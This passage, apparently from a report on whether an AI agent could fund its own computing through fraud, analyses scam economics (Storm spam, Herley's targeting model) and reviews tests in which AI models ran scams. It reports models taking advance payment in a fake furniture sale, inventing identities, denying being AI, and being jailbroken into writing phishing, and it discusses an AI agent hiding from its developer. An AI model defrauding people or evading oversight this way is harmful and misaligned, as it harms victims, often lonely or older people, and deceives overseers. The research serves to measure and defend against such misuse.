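The researchers doubted that much of the money was profit. Online pharmacies typically paid spammers 40–50% of each sale, which would leave Storm's operators about $1.75 million a year. Sending the messages could easily have cost more than that. Professional spammers charged a little under $80 per million messages, while Storm's campaign took in $7.86 per million, or $3.93 after the pharmacy took half. At those prices, hiring a spammer to run this campaign would have lost about $76 per million messages.

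The Storm botnet kept sending pharmacy spam, which suggests that the campaign made money for somebody. The researchers thought Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves on their own botnet, so their main cost was the work of two or three good programmers. Some evidence for this is that the campaign used nearly the same mix of email addresses as the messages that spread Storm. The researchers concluded that margins might be thin enough for new defences to make such spam unprofitable.

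An AI that had to pay for its computing would do badly at spam. At $3.93 per million messages, it would have to send about 166 million messages a day to cover the $651 daily cost of an eight-chip machine, even if sending them were free. By the same extrapolation, that is roughly a seventh of what the entire Storm botnet sent on an active day.

### Where the measured rate misleads

Kanich and colleagues caution strongly against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns. They mention an earlier spammer who reportedly sold a herbal stimulant to 0.036% of the people on a list of ten million, a rate about 4,500 times Storm's. Legitimate advertising by post got a response from 2.15% of recipients. Storm's sales also differ from investment fraud, because its customers wanted the product, mostly pills for "male enhancement", whereas a victim of investment fraud has to believe a lie.

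Combining Storm's conversion rate with the losses in the FBI's table would be just as wrong, because people do not hand over their savings at the rate they buy $98 worth of pills. At $118,500 per victim, one sale in 12.4 million messages would bring in over $9,500 per million messages, about 1,200 times what Storm earned. Investment fraudsters have to win a victim's trust first, so they contact far fewer people and spend far more on each. Messages that an AI tailors to the recipient may also get a very different response from Storm's bulk advertising.

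A measured response rate can also fall as a campaign grows. Storm sent 347.6 million messages to 213.8 million different addresses, so more than a third of the messages were repeats. Sending twice as many would probably not have doubled sales.

Closure time (T) also matters because some people respond late. Most visitors clicked within a day of receiving the message, but about 10% did so between a week and a month later, and a site that closes after a day loses those customers. Of the worker machines that sent delivery reports, 81% appeared on a widely used blocklist. Those added during the campaign were typically listed within an hour and a half of receiving their instructions to send spam. Storm survived because it had plenty of other infected computers, which an agent renting its own machines would not have.

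### What one human scam worker brings in

Income per worker would be a more useful benchmark for an AI agent, because it measures what one person can earn by talking to victims. Reliable figures are scarce because police and victims know how much money was lost, but rarely how many people worked on the scam or for how long.

The FBI report gives victims' losses for two individual operations. In December 2025, Indian police working with the FBI raided a call centre in Noida and arrested six people. The operation had defrauded more than 600 Americans by posing as technical support and US government agencies, and its victims had reported losses of more than $48.7 million, or about $81,000 each. In November 2025, an FBI task force in San Diego acted against a network suspected of defrauding more than 500 older Americans of over $40 million, or about $80,000 each. Both averages are nearly twice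 the FBI's figure for technical-support fraud as a whole, probably because investigators target the most damaging groups.

The six people arrested in Noida were probably not the call centre's entire staff, so dividing the losses by six, which gives $8 million each, probably overstates what each worker brought in. In a hypothetical call centre with 50 people working for two years, each would have brought in $487,000 a year. With 200 people working for four years, the figure would be $61,000. The published losses are consistent with either scenario.

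Southeast Asia's scam compounds are even harder to assess. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. A machine to run one AI agent costs about $238,000 a year, so those losses would cover about 30,000 machines. If more people than that worked on these scams, they each brought in less than the cost of a machine, on average, from reported American losses. Including unreported losses and victims in other countries would raise that threshold. The compounds also use forced labour, which keeps their wage bill below normal, so an AI would not necessarily be cheaper.

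Under the previous section's assumptions about lost payments and marked-up computing, an agent that matched the $61,000 worker in the Noida range could buy about $21,000 worth of computing a year, and one that matched the $487,000 worker could buy about $170,000 worth. Either agent could afford a place on a machine shared by 20 agents, at about $12,000 a year, but not a machine of its own. Whether fraud covers the cost of computing may therefore depend more on how many conversations one machine can handle at once than on how good the agent is at scamming.

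## Which victims are worth approaching

The number of conversations a machine can hold matters because most of the people a scammer talks to never pay. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley models when a scammer should pursue everyone and when to be selective, and shows how few victims a selective scammer finds.

### When it pays to pursue everyone

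Herley's scammer faces N people. A share d of them, the victim density, are viable. Pursuing a viable victim brings a net gain of G, while pursuing anyone else costs C and brings in nothing. The scammer can't see who is viable, and ends up pursuing a share tp of the viable victims (the true positive rate) and a share fp of everyone else (the false positive rate). The expected profit is

(d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)·N

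The first part is the gain from people who pay, and the second is the effort wasted on the attacker's false positives. Pursuing someone means spending effort on them, for example by answering their replies. The opening email doesn't count, because sending one more takes almost no effort.

If someone believes the whole story but the bank blocks the transfer, that person is also a false positive, and the scammer has wasted all the work of persuading them.

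A scammer who pursues everyone has tp = 1 and fp = 1. This makes a profit if d·G is greater than (1 − d)·C, which rearranges to

d > C/(G + C)

At a density of 1%, there are 99 failures for every success, so the net gain per victim has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. If each conversation takes $20 of a worker's time, that is more than $1,980. At a density of 1 in 10,000, the gain has to exceed about $200,000, which is well above the average loss in the FBI's investment fraud complaints.

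### Why scarce victims are so hard to find

A scammer can do better by guessing who will pay. In Herley's model, the scammer scores each person on observable traits, such as where they live or work, and pursues everyone above a cutoff. A high cutoff wastes little effort but misses most viable victims, and lowering it catches more of them along with many more people who will never pay. Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide how abnormal a test result must be before they treat someone. Plotting the share of viable victims pursued (tp) against the share of non-viable people pursued (fp) for every cutoff the scammer could choose gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

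The better a score separates viable victims from other people, the more viable victims the scammer can reach for the same wasted effort. Herley measures this separation by how often a randomly chosen viable victim scores higher than a randomly chosen other person. Random scores would give 50%, and his main example assumes 90%.

Lowering the cutoff is worthwhile as long as the extra viable victims bring in more than the extra false positives cost. Profit is highest where the two are equal, which is the point where the slope of the curve is

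(1 − d)/d × C/G

The curve is steep at strict cutoffs and flattens as the cutoff falls. A lower density makes the required slope steeper, so the scammer has to be stricter. Herley works through a case in which the gain is nine times the cost. For 100,000 people, with a cost of $1 and a gain of $9, it comes out like this:

| | Density 10% | Density 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of viable victims pursued | 81.8% | 34% |
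| Share of other people pursued | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Number of victims | 8,180 | 340 |
| Profit | $57,240 | about $1,800 |

Density fell by a factor of 10, but the number of victims fell by a factor of 24, because the scammer also had to give up on most of the viable people who remained.

This second effect grows as victims become scarcer. When the gain is 100 times the cost and density falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the number of victims falls by a factor of about 1,000. Scarcity accounts for a factor of 10 and the stricter cutoff for a factor of 100. In a country of 200 million people, the scammer goes from about four victims to none.

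These results depend heavily on how good the score is. A scammer with a 90% score should pursue only 0.19% of viable victims, while one with a 99% score could pursue 32%. But Herley thinks building such a score might take hundreds of examples of past victims, which are hard to collect when victims are rare, and an AI new to fraud would have none of its own.

A scammer could also easily misjudge the opportunity. In Herley's example, a scammer overestimates density by a factor of 10 and the gain by a factor of 5, and believes the score is 99% accurate when it is 90%. They earn about 1/6,900 of what they expected.

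A scammer with little money may go broke even if their estimate is correct. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20. A scammer who starts with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts, and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. A self-funding agent would have to pay for its computing until its first success.

### The "Nigerian" letter

Herley used the model to explain why scammers so often mention Nigeria in one kind of advance-fee fraud. Their emails offer a share of a fortune to anyone who helps move it abroad, and they then ask for money to cover fees. In a collection of these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Yet so many people associate Nigeria with the scam that almost any other country would seem a better choice.

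His explanation is that the letter sets the cutoff. Emails are nearly free, but somebody has to carry on a long correspondence with each person who replies. An absurd story puts off people who would have asked questions and eventually backed out, so those who still reply are unusually likely to pay. People with different hidden traits separate themselves by what they choose to do, which economists call a separating equilibrium, as in Marginal Revolution's *Spam and the separating equilibrium* (2012).

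In a hypothetical example, a scammer sends either a plausible letter or an absurd one to ten million people. Every reply leads to a conversation, and everyone who pays sends $2,000.

| | Plausible letter | Absurd letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies | 10,000 | 200 |
| People who pay | 50 | 20 |
| Total payments | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Profit at $20 per conversation | −$100,000 | $36,000 |
| Profit at 2 cents per conversation | $99,800 | $39,996 |

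At $20 per conversation, the plausible letter finds more victims and loses a lot of money.

In *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* (Cognition and Culture), the anthropologist Radu Umbres objects that Herley knows which emails people sent but not which ones made money. Beginners might send most of the Nigerian letters and earn almost nothing, while a few scammers with better stories take most of the profit.

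Umbres suggests other reasons the letter has survived. The first scammers may really have been Nigerian, and their friends and relatives may have copied what worked. Local connections can also help. He once heard of con artists who received an American "partner" in government offices, where one of them posed as a minister. If many scammers elsewhere were pretending to be Nigerian, that would support Herley, but Umbres thinks even that could have other explanations.

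The security blog flyingpenguin, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, makes the harsher criticism that Herley's argument is a tautology, like saying that worms catch the fish that bite worms. This seems wrong, because Herley predicts that a more believable letter would get more replies but earn less, and that could turn out to be false. Nobody seems to have tested it. There is also some evidence that absurd letters were not the only profitable approach, even when humans handled all the correspondence. *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* (2015) reports that these scams were becoming more targeted, which made them believable to more people and increased their yield.

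Umbres's objection weakens Herley's account of the letter but not the formula, which only adds up gains and costs and so applies even if scammers chose Nigeria out of habit.

### When a conversation costs two cents

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers expected language models to change these costs. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes most scams as starting with an automated step before a human takes over. If a model could also handle the first few exchanges, it might identify gullible people automatically and make scams cheaper to run.

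In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023), the security researchers Schneier and Raghavan apply this idea to Herley's model. They argue that the labour of persuading people limits human scammers more than the number of replies does. A chatbot removes that limit, so one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. They also expect the pool of victims to grow, because far more people will believe a subtle and flexible scammer than one posing as a Nigerian prince.

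Under Herley's condition, with a gain of $1,980 and a cost of $20, pursuing everyone is profitable only if more than 1% of people are viable. If the cost drops to 2 cents per conversation, that threshold falls to about 1 in 99,000. Two cents is realistic for a short exchange, since Squire (2026) paid about 1.5 cents per simulated conversation in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, but persuading someone to part with $2,000 would probably take longer.

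The effect is just as large for a scammer who uses a score. Suppose 100 people in a population of one million are viable, and the scammer has Herley's 90% score. The best cutoff at each cost gives these results:

| | Human, $20 per conversation | AI, 2 cents per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viable victims pursued | 5 | 98 |
| Other people pursued | 290 | 640,000 |
| Profit | about $4,500 | about $182,000 |

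The human scammer leaves 95 viable victims alone because finding them would cost too much, while the AI pursues nearly all of them by talking to almost two-thirds of the population.

Cheap conversations also remove the reason to send the absurd letter. At 2 cents per conversation, the plausible letter in the earlier example earns $99,800, about two and a half times as much as the absurd one. The plausible letter earns more whenever a conversation costs less than about $6.

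Cheap conversation also weakens the protection that comes from different people falling for different scams. Herley shows that if a scammer's best strategy is to pursue 34% of the viable victims of one scam, dividing those victims equally among 20 scams lowers the share to about 2%, because each scam has a twentieth of the density of viable victims. He calculates that everyone could be vulnerable to some scam while fewer than 1% became victims. But this protection depends on the cost of pursuing each small group. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models could make it affordable to tailor attacks to individual targets, which until now has been worthwhile mainly for valuable ones.

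*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison in dollars for phishing emails written for a particular person. A human expert needed half an hour per email, worth about $17 at the average US wage. The paper assumes that a successful email earns $136, so at least 1 in 8 recipients would have to pay for the human to break even. The AI version cost five cents and took a minute of someone's time, which lowers the break-even rate to about 1 in 217. The paper's middle estimate implies that about 1 in 80 would pay, so the human would lose money and the AI would make a profit.

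That estimate is shaky, because Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for how often a click on a phishing link leads to money and used conversion rates from legitimate marketing instead. They also left out the work of turning a click into money, so they think their profit estimates are probably too high. They add that large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

### What takes the place of wages

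Talking to the wrong person can get a scammer caught, as well as wasting wages. Herley assumes this risk is negligible for online scammers, which may be reasonable for a human in a country whose police ignore the crime. It is a poor assumption for an AI that is hiding from its developer or renting computers under a false identity.

In the example above, the AI talks to 640,000 people who will never pay. If one in 1,000 of them reports it, it gets 640 reports, while the human scammer would probably get none. Suppose each report costs the AI an account or phone number worth $300. This adds 30 cents to the average cost of a false positive, or $192,000 in total, which eliminates the profit.

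The AI could respond by being choosier. At a cost of 32 cents per false positive, its most profitable strategy is to pursue 74 of the 100 viable victims and about 121,000 other people, for a profit of around $108,000. Reports therefore restore some selectivity, but the AI still earns over 20 times as much as the human. To make the AI as selective as the human, reports would have to cost it $20 per false positive.

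A greater danger for the AI is that one conversation exposes the whole operation. If each conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading investigators to the machine the AI runs on, the human's 295 conversations carry a total risk of about 0.3%, while the AI's 640,000 carry a risk of about 99.8%. Being able to hold many conversations at low cost is therefore of little use to an AI that must avoid attention.

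Payment accounts can also run out. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, simulated a scammer with 50 accounts who loses one whenever a decoy victim learns its details. When they cut the cost of each turn of conversation to an eighth, the scammer stopped abandoning suspicious contacts, so decoys got the account details more often and the accounts ran out after 543 contacts instead of 758. The average payoff per contact rose from 29.3 points to 40.1, but the total payoff fell slightly, from about 22,200 points to 21,800.

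Contacting people faster didn't help either. When the simulated scammer went eight times as fast, the accounts lasted for about the same number of contacts, so they ran out in an eighth of the time.

The simulation probably exaggerates the problem. Decoys made up 30% of contacts, everyone else was a potential victim, and the scammer could not replace lost accounts. Conversations with real victims also cost nothing, so making conversation cheaper saved less. The simulation still shows how cheaper conversation can fail to raise total income when another resource is scarce.

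An agent that instead reaches its limit on outgoing email, as the Qwen agent did in Bottleneck Labs' test, has to choose recipients carefully, because each message to someone who will never pay replaces one that might have worked. But it has even less reason to send an absurd letter, because ten million absurd letters bring in only 20 payments, while ten million plausible ones bring in 50.

Lost accounts could make the absurd letter worthwhile again. If the scammer loses a $300 account in one conversation out of 50, each conversation costs $6 more on average, and the two letters earn about the same. However, a scammer doesn't have to reveal an account to everyone who replies. In the simulation, the scammer usually shares payment details late, after judging from the conversation whether the other person is genuine. An AI can do this screening for a few cents, so it may not need the absurd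 letter.

### Who loses money, and who loses it again

Herley's results depend on how well a scammer can tell viable victims from everyone else. Research on real victims suggests this is difficult, but it also shows that people who have paid once are at high risk of paying again.

Age is a weaker guide to who will fall for fraud than news coverage suggests. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) reports that researchers have not agreed on whether older people are more likely to become victims. Surveys can undercount older victims, who are less likely to report what happened, so some of the best evidence comes from fraudsters' own records.

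*Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2023) used the records of four mail fraud operations with nearly a million US victims. Victims in their 70s and 80s had a 9% higher risk of paying again than those in their 50s, and victims in their 20s had a 24% lower risk. These differences are modest and apply to people who had already paid once.

Loneliness and money trouble may matter more than age. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 823 people aged 60 and over at addresses from which someone had recently mailed money to a scam. People who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency reported 30% more incidents of fraud in the past year. Each one-point increase on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with 46% more incidents. Playing the lottery and answering calls from strangers were also associated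 with more fraud, but age was not. Living with others, seeing friends and family often, and asking trusted people for financial advice gave no measurable protection.

Together, these factors explained only 23% of the variation in how often people were defrauded, even though the researchers could ask about private matters that a stranger would not know. This fits Herley's doubt that scammers can build very accurate scores. But everyone in the sample lived at an address from which someone had sent money to a scam, so the survey can't show what distinguishes victims from people who never pay.

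Repeat victimisation is much clearer. The survey started with 16,903 usable return addresses from envelopes that US postal inspectors had intercepted over 17 months. Only 2,857 different addresses appeared among them, or about six payments per address. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021) examined two decades of seized records covering more than two million victims. The 10,000 people who paid most often each paid between 82 and 562 times. They were 78 years old on average and lost about $4,700 each, with an average payment of no more than $57.

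Repeat payments make a victim worth more to a long-running fraud than to a short one. The operations in these records lasted for years, while an agent that loses its channel after a few days might collect only the first payment. To make up for the lost payments, it would have to keep finding new victims, which is the hardest part of the business in Herley's model.

Defenders can also use this pattern to help people at risk, whom they can often identify from payments they have already intercepted. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with known victims. One group received a letter from postal inspectors telling them that they had paid a scam and that other scammers might target them. A second group received the letter and five more mailings about fraud, and a control group received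 nothing. The warnings significantly reduced repeat victimisation.

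## How well AI-run scams work in tests and in practice

Cheap conversations only help an AI if enough of them end in a payment. Some researchers have tested whether models are willing to run a scam, and others have tested whether a model can persuade another model playing the victim. Others have tried AI-written messages on real people, who might click a link or install an app but never lost any money. Only criminal cases can show how much money AI-run scams take, and few of them include figures.

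### Ten models offer free furniture

The most detailed test of a complete scam conversation is Squire's, from November 2026. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, had ten models play an online marketplace seller who gives away patio furniture but wants the buyer to pay for delivery in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. Squire gave the models ordinary instructions and did not try to get around their safety training. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, 1,200 in all, and played both seller and buyer.

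In 737 conversations (61%), the buyer paid before receiving anything, typically by the third turn. The models behaved very differently:

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Took payment in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer walked away | Model cost per payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 | 0.1 cents |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 0.4 cents |
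| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 cents |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 26 | 0.3 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 | 5.4 cents |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 89 | 12 | 17 | 0.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 2.6 cents |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 | 3.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 13.3 cents |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Each model had 120 conversations, and the table omits five conversations that ended without a clear result. Grok refused every time. Opus rarely refused, but in most of its conversations it agreed that the buyer could pay when the furniture arrived, which would have protected a real person as well as a refusal would. Counting only refusals would make Opus look about as risky as GPT, even though GPT took the money in 90 conversations and Opus in 25.

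All four buyers wanted the furniture and were willing to pay a delivery fee, but they needed different amounts of reassurance. Three of them, including one who disliked paying in advance, each paid in 87% to 92% of conversations. The fourth, the "guarded" buyer, didn't want to send money to a stranger without some sign that the seller was a traceable person, and paid in 21% (50 of 236). These figures exclude conversations in which the seller refused or broke off to warn the buyer.

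Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM received 46 of those 50 payments after inventing the identity the buyer had asked for. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer, who paid in all 16. The test confined both sides to the chat, so the simulated buyer couldn't call the number as a real buyer could have. The guarded buyer's 21% may therefore overstate how often people who check would pay.

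### Taking the money anyway

In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages showed that it had noticed it might be running a scam. The seller still took the money in 133 of these, and the buyer kept it in the other 339. Recognition did help, since buyers paid 48% of the time when the seller noticed the problem and carried on selling, compared with 85% when the seller's readable reasoning showed no such suspicion. The count is incomplete because the reasoning of GPT and Grok was hidden.

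The reasoning of the sellers that carried on was mostly about whether they were being honest, and little of it was about what the buyer could lose. In one conversation, Sonnet reasoned that "I do intend to deliver". The instructions never mentioned a scam or told the seller that the furniture didn't exist, so a model could interpret its role as an honest seller with an awkward payment policy. The 61% therefore measures willingness to follow instructions that look like a scam. The 133 conversations are better evidence of willingness to defraud someone, though even there some models justified their actions as only role-play.

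Models suspected that the whole situation was staged in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning. Squire thinks this made the models look slightly safer than they are, since the suspicious ones were mostly those that refused to take part. A higher reasoning setting made little difference to GPT's results. In 40 extra conversations at that setting, it took money from all 30 of the easier buyers and none of the 10 guarded ones.

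### Why 61% is not a conversion rate

An agent estimating its income could not use 61% as its conversion rate (p), because Squire's buyers had already found the listing, wanted the item and accepted the idea of a delivery fee. Nearly all of them were viable victims in Herley's model.

The buyers were also models, and they knew they were in a simulation. Because the same model played both sides, a high payment rate could come from a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. Some buyers also behaved in ways that people probably wouldn't. In one conversation between Muse and itself, the seller warned the buyer not to send money. The buyer treated the warning as an attempt to hijack its instructions, then paid after the seller went back to its pitch.

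The cost figure is more useful. All 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. That covers both the buyer's and the seller's side, and a scammer would pay only for the seller's. Each payment was $35 or $70. An agent with its own machine, which needs $1,860 a day from victims, would need 54 payments of $35. At Squire's average cost per payment, the conversations needed to get them would cost $1.35. If real people were a hundred times harder to persuade, they would cost $135, which is still small next to the $1,890 in payments.

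The agent would have more trouble finding 54 people a day. Squire's test left out the marketplace accounts, the listings and the accounts that receive the money. A real seller needs all of these to last until buyers turn up and pay.

### When refusals matter

Models refused far more often in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonating company bosses. Each test was a fixed series of 12 requests that followed a crime from planning to expansion. Of the 20,088 responses, 88.5% were refusals or too general to be useful, and 5.6% contained material a criminal could use immediately.

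Squire's result probably differs mostly because the researchers made different requests. Mai and colleagues asked for help with a crime, often stating the criminal purpose, while Squire gave the models a sales job. The models helped Mai and colleagues more when the requests sounded innocent. A model that declines to explain how a scam works may still carry one out when the task looks like selling furniture.

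Refusals also depend on the model and sometimes vary between chats with the same model. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) made 240 requests to six models for deceptive messages aimed at older people. GPT-5 and Claude complied least often, while each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one category. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (reprinted by Carrier Management, 2025), Grok refused a reporter's request, then fulfilled it a few minutes later in a new chat.

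These tests measure what a model will do when a person instructs it. A self-funding agent would have no one instructing it, so its behavior would depend on whether its training still restrains it. That training may restrain it only partly, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

If the agent paid another company for a model to hold the conversations, that model's refusals might not matter much. Squire's four cheapest sellers, which cost less than half a cent per payment, refused once in 480 conversations. The agent could also use an open-weight model retrained to remove its safeguards. Mai and colleagues tested two such models, which gave immediately usable material in 22.5% of their responses.

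### Phone scams in the laboratory

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether agents built on GPT-4o could carry out five phone scams, including the steps on real websites. The agents succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts, at an average cost of under 75 cents per success. Many of the failures came from mishearing a username or password. A researcher played a victim who believed everything, so the test did not measure persuasion.

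In *ScamAgents* (2025), the best of three models completed all four steps of a simulated scam call in 74 of its 100 runs. Both tests used models that are now old, so a current agent would probably fail less often, although better website skills would not make a suspicious person hand over a password.

### Getting real people to click

The previous section's comparison of human and AI phishing costs comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, a study that also tested its emails on people. Phishing messages try to trick people into opening a harmful link or revealing private information. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers, mostly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. The volunteers stated where they worked or studied and in what field, and they expected marketing emails tailored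 to them. They did not know that the researchers would send phishing emails or track their clicks.

| Type of email | Share of people who clicked |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary spam, edited until email programs accepted it | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections where needed | 56% |

The AI matched the experts, and human corrections added almost nothing. But the groups were very small. About 14 of the 26 people in the AI's group clicked, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The methods also differed. The experts wrote one email offering research jobs for their whole group, which suited students but would not suit a mixed audience, while the AI looked up each person online and wrote to them individually.

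Other features of the study probably raised the click rate. The AI found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets, but the targets had supplied their affiliation and field, which made them easier to identify. They had also agreed to receive emails. However, only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their $5 reward within a week. Some of the others may never have read the email, in which case the click rate was higher among those who did.

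Less personal emails did much worse in a test on older people. Heiding, Lermen and Reuters recruited 108 older volunteers in California and sent each of them one to three emails from a set of nine written by chatbots. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails sent. The AI in the 2024 study got about 12 times as many clicks per email. Its research on each target probably explains some of that difference, but the change of audience could too, and we can't separate the two effects using these studies.

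The test on older people had no group that received human-written emails. The nearest comparison comes from Proofpoint, a security company whose customers send fake phishing emails to their own staff. Reuters reported that 5.8% of the millions of emails sent this way in 2024 fooled the recipient. The chatbots' emails therefore did about as well as those used in routine office tests, even though reporters had picked the nine most promising out of several dozen. The volunteers may have been unusually careful because they knew they were in a study of emails.

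A click also doesn't mean the scammer gets paid. One of the 12 people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently given his card details to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

Two newer studies used weaker measures than clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people in a survey whether they would open a link. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate how suspicious AI-written emails looked, because testing the emails on the people they targeted would have raised serious ethical concerns. Researchers have better models to test than they did in 2024, but these studies provide less evidence about whether people would fall for the scams.

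### A week of friendship and a request

Larger frauds usually depend on trust that a scammer builds over weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested the trust-building part of a romance scam on 22 people. Each participant spent a week texting two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. They had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

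The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the humans persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also said they trusted the AI more, and they sent it most of their messages. Several described it as a good listener. Some briefly suspected that it was an AI but accepted its denials, and they forgave mistakes such as forgetting a participant's name.

The result is striking because the agent was built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which current models have long overtaken. But it is fragile, since the gap was only six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may have chosen the app they found more useful. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their jobs, and an experienced scammer might have done better.

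The participants also had to keep talking, so the experiment could not measure how many would have stopped replying in the first few messages, when a real scammer loses many people. Of the 32 people who started the main study, 10 dropped out, for reasons the researchers describe as unrelated to the conversations. Installing a free app also costs nothing, so the 46% figure does not show how many would have sent money.

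*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a different experiment, in which neither AI nor human advice changed how much money people chose to give to charity. The researchers recruited 600 people, a quarter of them to act as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody.

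This experiment is only partly comparable with fraud, because the participants knew whether they were talking to an AI, the conversation was short, and nobody was lying to them. But it was the only one of these experiments on people where their choices could cost them money. A chatbot's popularity as a conversation partner is evidently not enough to predict what people will do with their money.

The safeguards on commercial models did little to interfere with the romance scam. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pass as human, then repeatedly asked them whether they were AIs. The models denied it every time. The researchers also ran 250 simulated romance scam conversations through content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. None of the filters correctly identified any of them, because the messages were friendly and supportive. Meta's filter did catch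 97.6% of simulated tax scams, in which the scammer makes threats.

### What scam compounds leave to people

The same paper has some of the best evidence on how criminals use AI. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate, polish their writing and draft replies, which they copied into the chat. Three former forced labourers told Reuters much the same.

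The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where some 87% of staff made first contact with targets and built their trust. Most of this work is repetitive, text-based and scripted, so a language model could plausibly do it. Some groups had begun to automate first messages and were testing software that let one worker hold several conversations at once. None of the interviewees reported an operation that had fully automated trust-building, let alone a whole scam.

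People also persuaded targets to invest, which is the stage that brings in the money. Every interviewee said that senior specialists took over once a target trusted the worker. This stage is short, and one mistake can waste weeks of preparation, so the groups gave it to their most skilled staff. People also managed the fake investment sites and laundered the proceeds. A self-funding agent would have to do all of this itself or hire someone who could.

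According to the interviewees, cost was the main obstacle to further automation, because trafficked workers still cost less than a model. That may have changed. Squire's conversations cost roughly a quarter of a cent per message, so sending 40 messages a day for 30 days, or 1,200 in total, would cost about $3. A long relationship costs more per message, because the model has to reread more of the conversation, so suppose the real figure is ten times higher, or $30 per target. If one target in a hundred eventually pays, an invented rate, the AI spends $3,000 on conversation for each victim. The average loss in romance fraud complaints to the FBI is about $40,100.

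On these assumptions, an AI could afford to run the conversations even if a trafficked worker would be cheaper. But if it were worse than the compounds' specialists at getting targets to pay, its success rate might be far below one in a hundred.

### What AI-assisted fraud has taken

Official counts suggest that AI is becoming more common in fraud, but they don't show how much money AI-assisted fraud makes. Report Fraud, the UK's national reporting service, recorded a 370% increase in 2025–26 in reports that identified AI as having helped the fraud, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI. That could mean a rise from 20 reports to 94 or from 20,000 to 94,000. Some of the increase may come from victims and police getting better at spotting AI, or quicker to blame it. Like the FBI's AI label, Report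 Fraud's doesn't show how much of the work the AI did.

Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught and banned scammers who used Claude to make their messages more believable, and OpenAI said that it also cuts off scammers. These bans are evidence of attempted fraud, but they don't show how many victims paid.

The largest individual loss in these sources is $25 million, which a finance worker at a British engineering company paid after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Fang and colleagues mention it as an example of criminals using deepfakes, or fake video and audio made with AI. They distinguish such cases from scams that an AI conducts by itself, which they did not think were widespread in 2024. The $25 million would pay for a thousand-chip research cluster for about ten months, but a single famous case is a poor guide to what the average attempt earns, since failed attempts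 are rarely reported.

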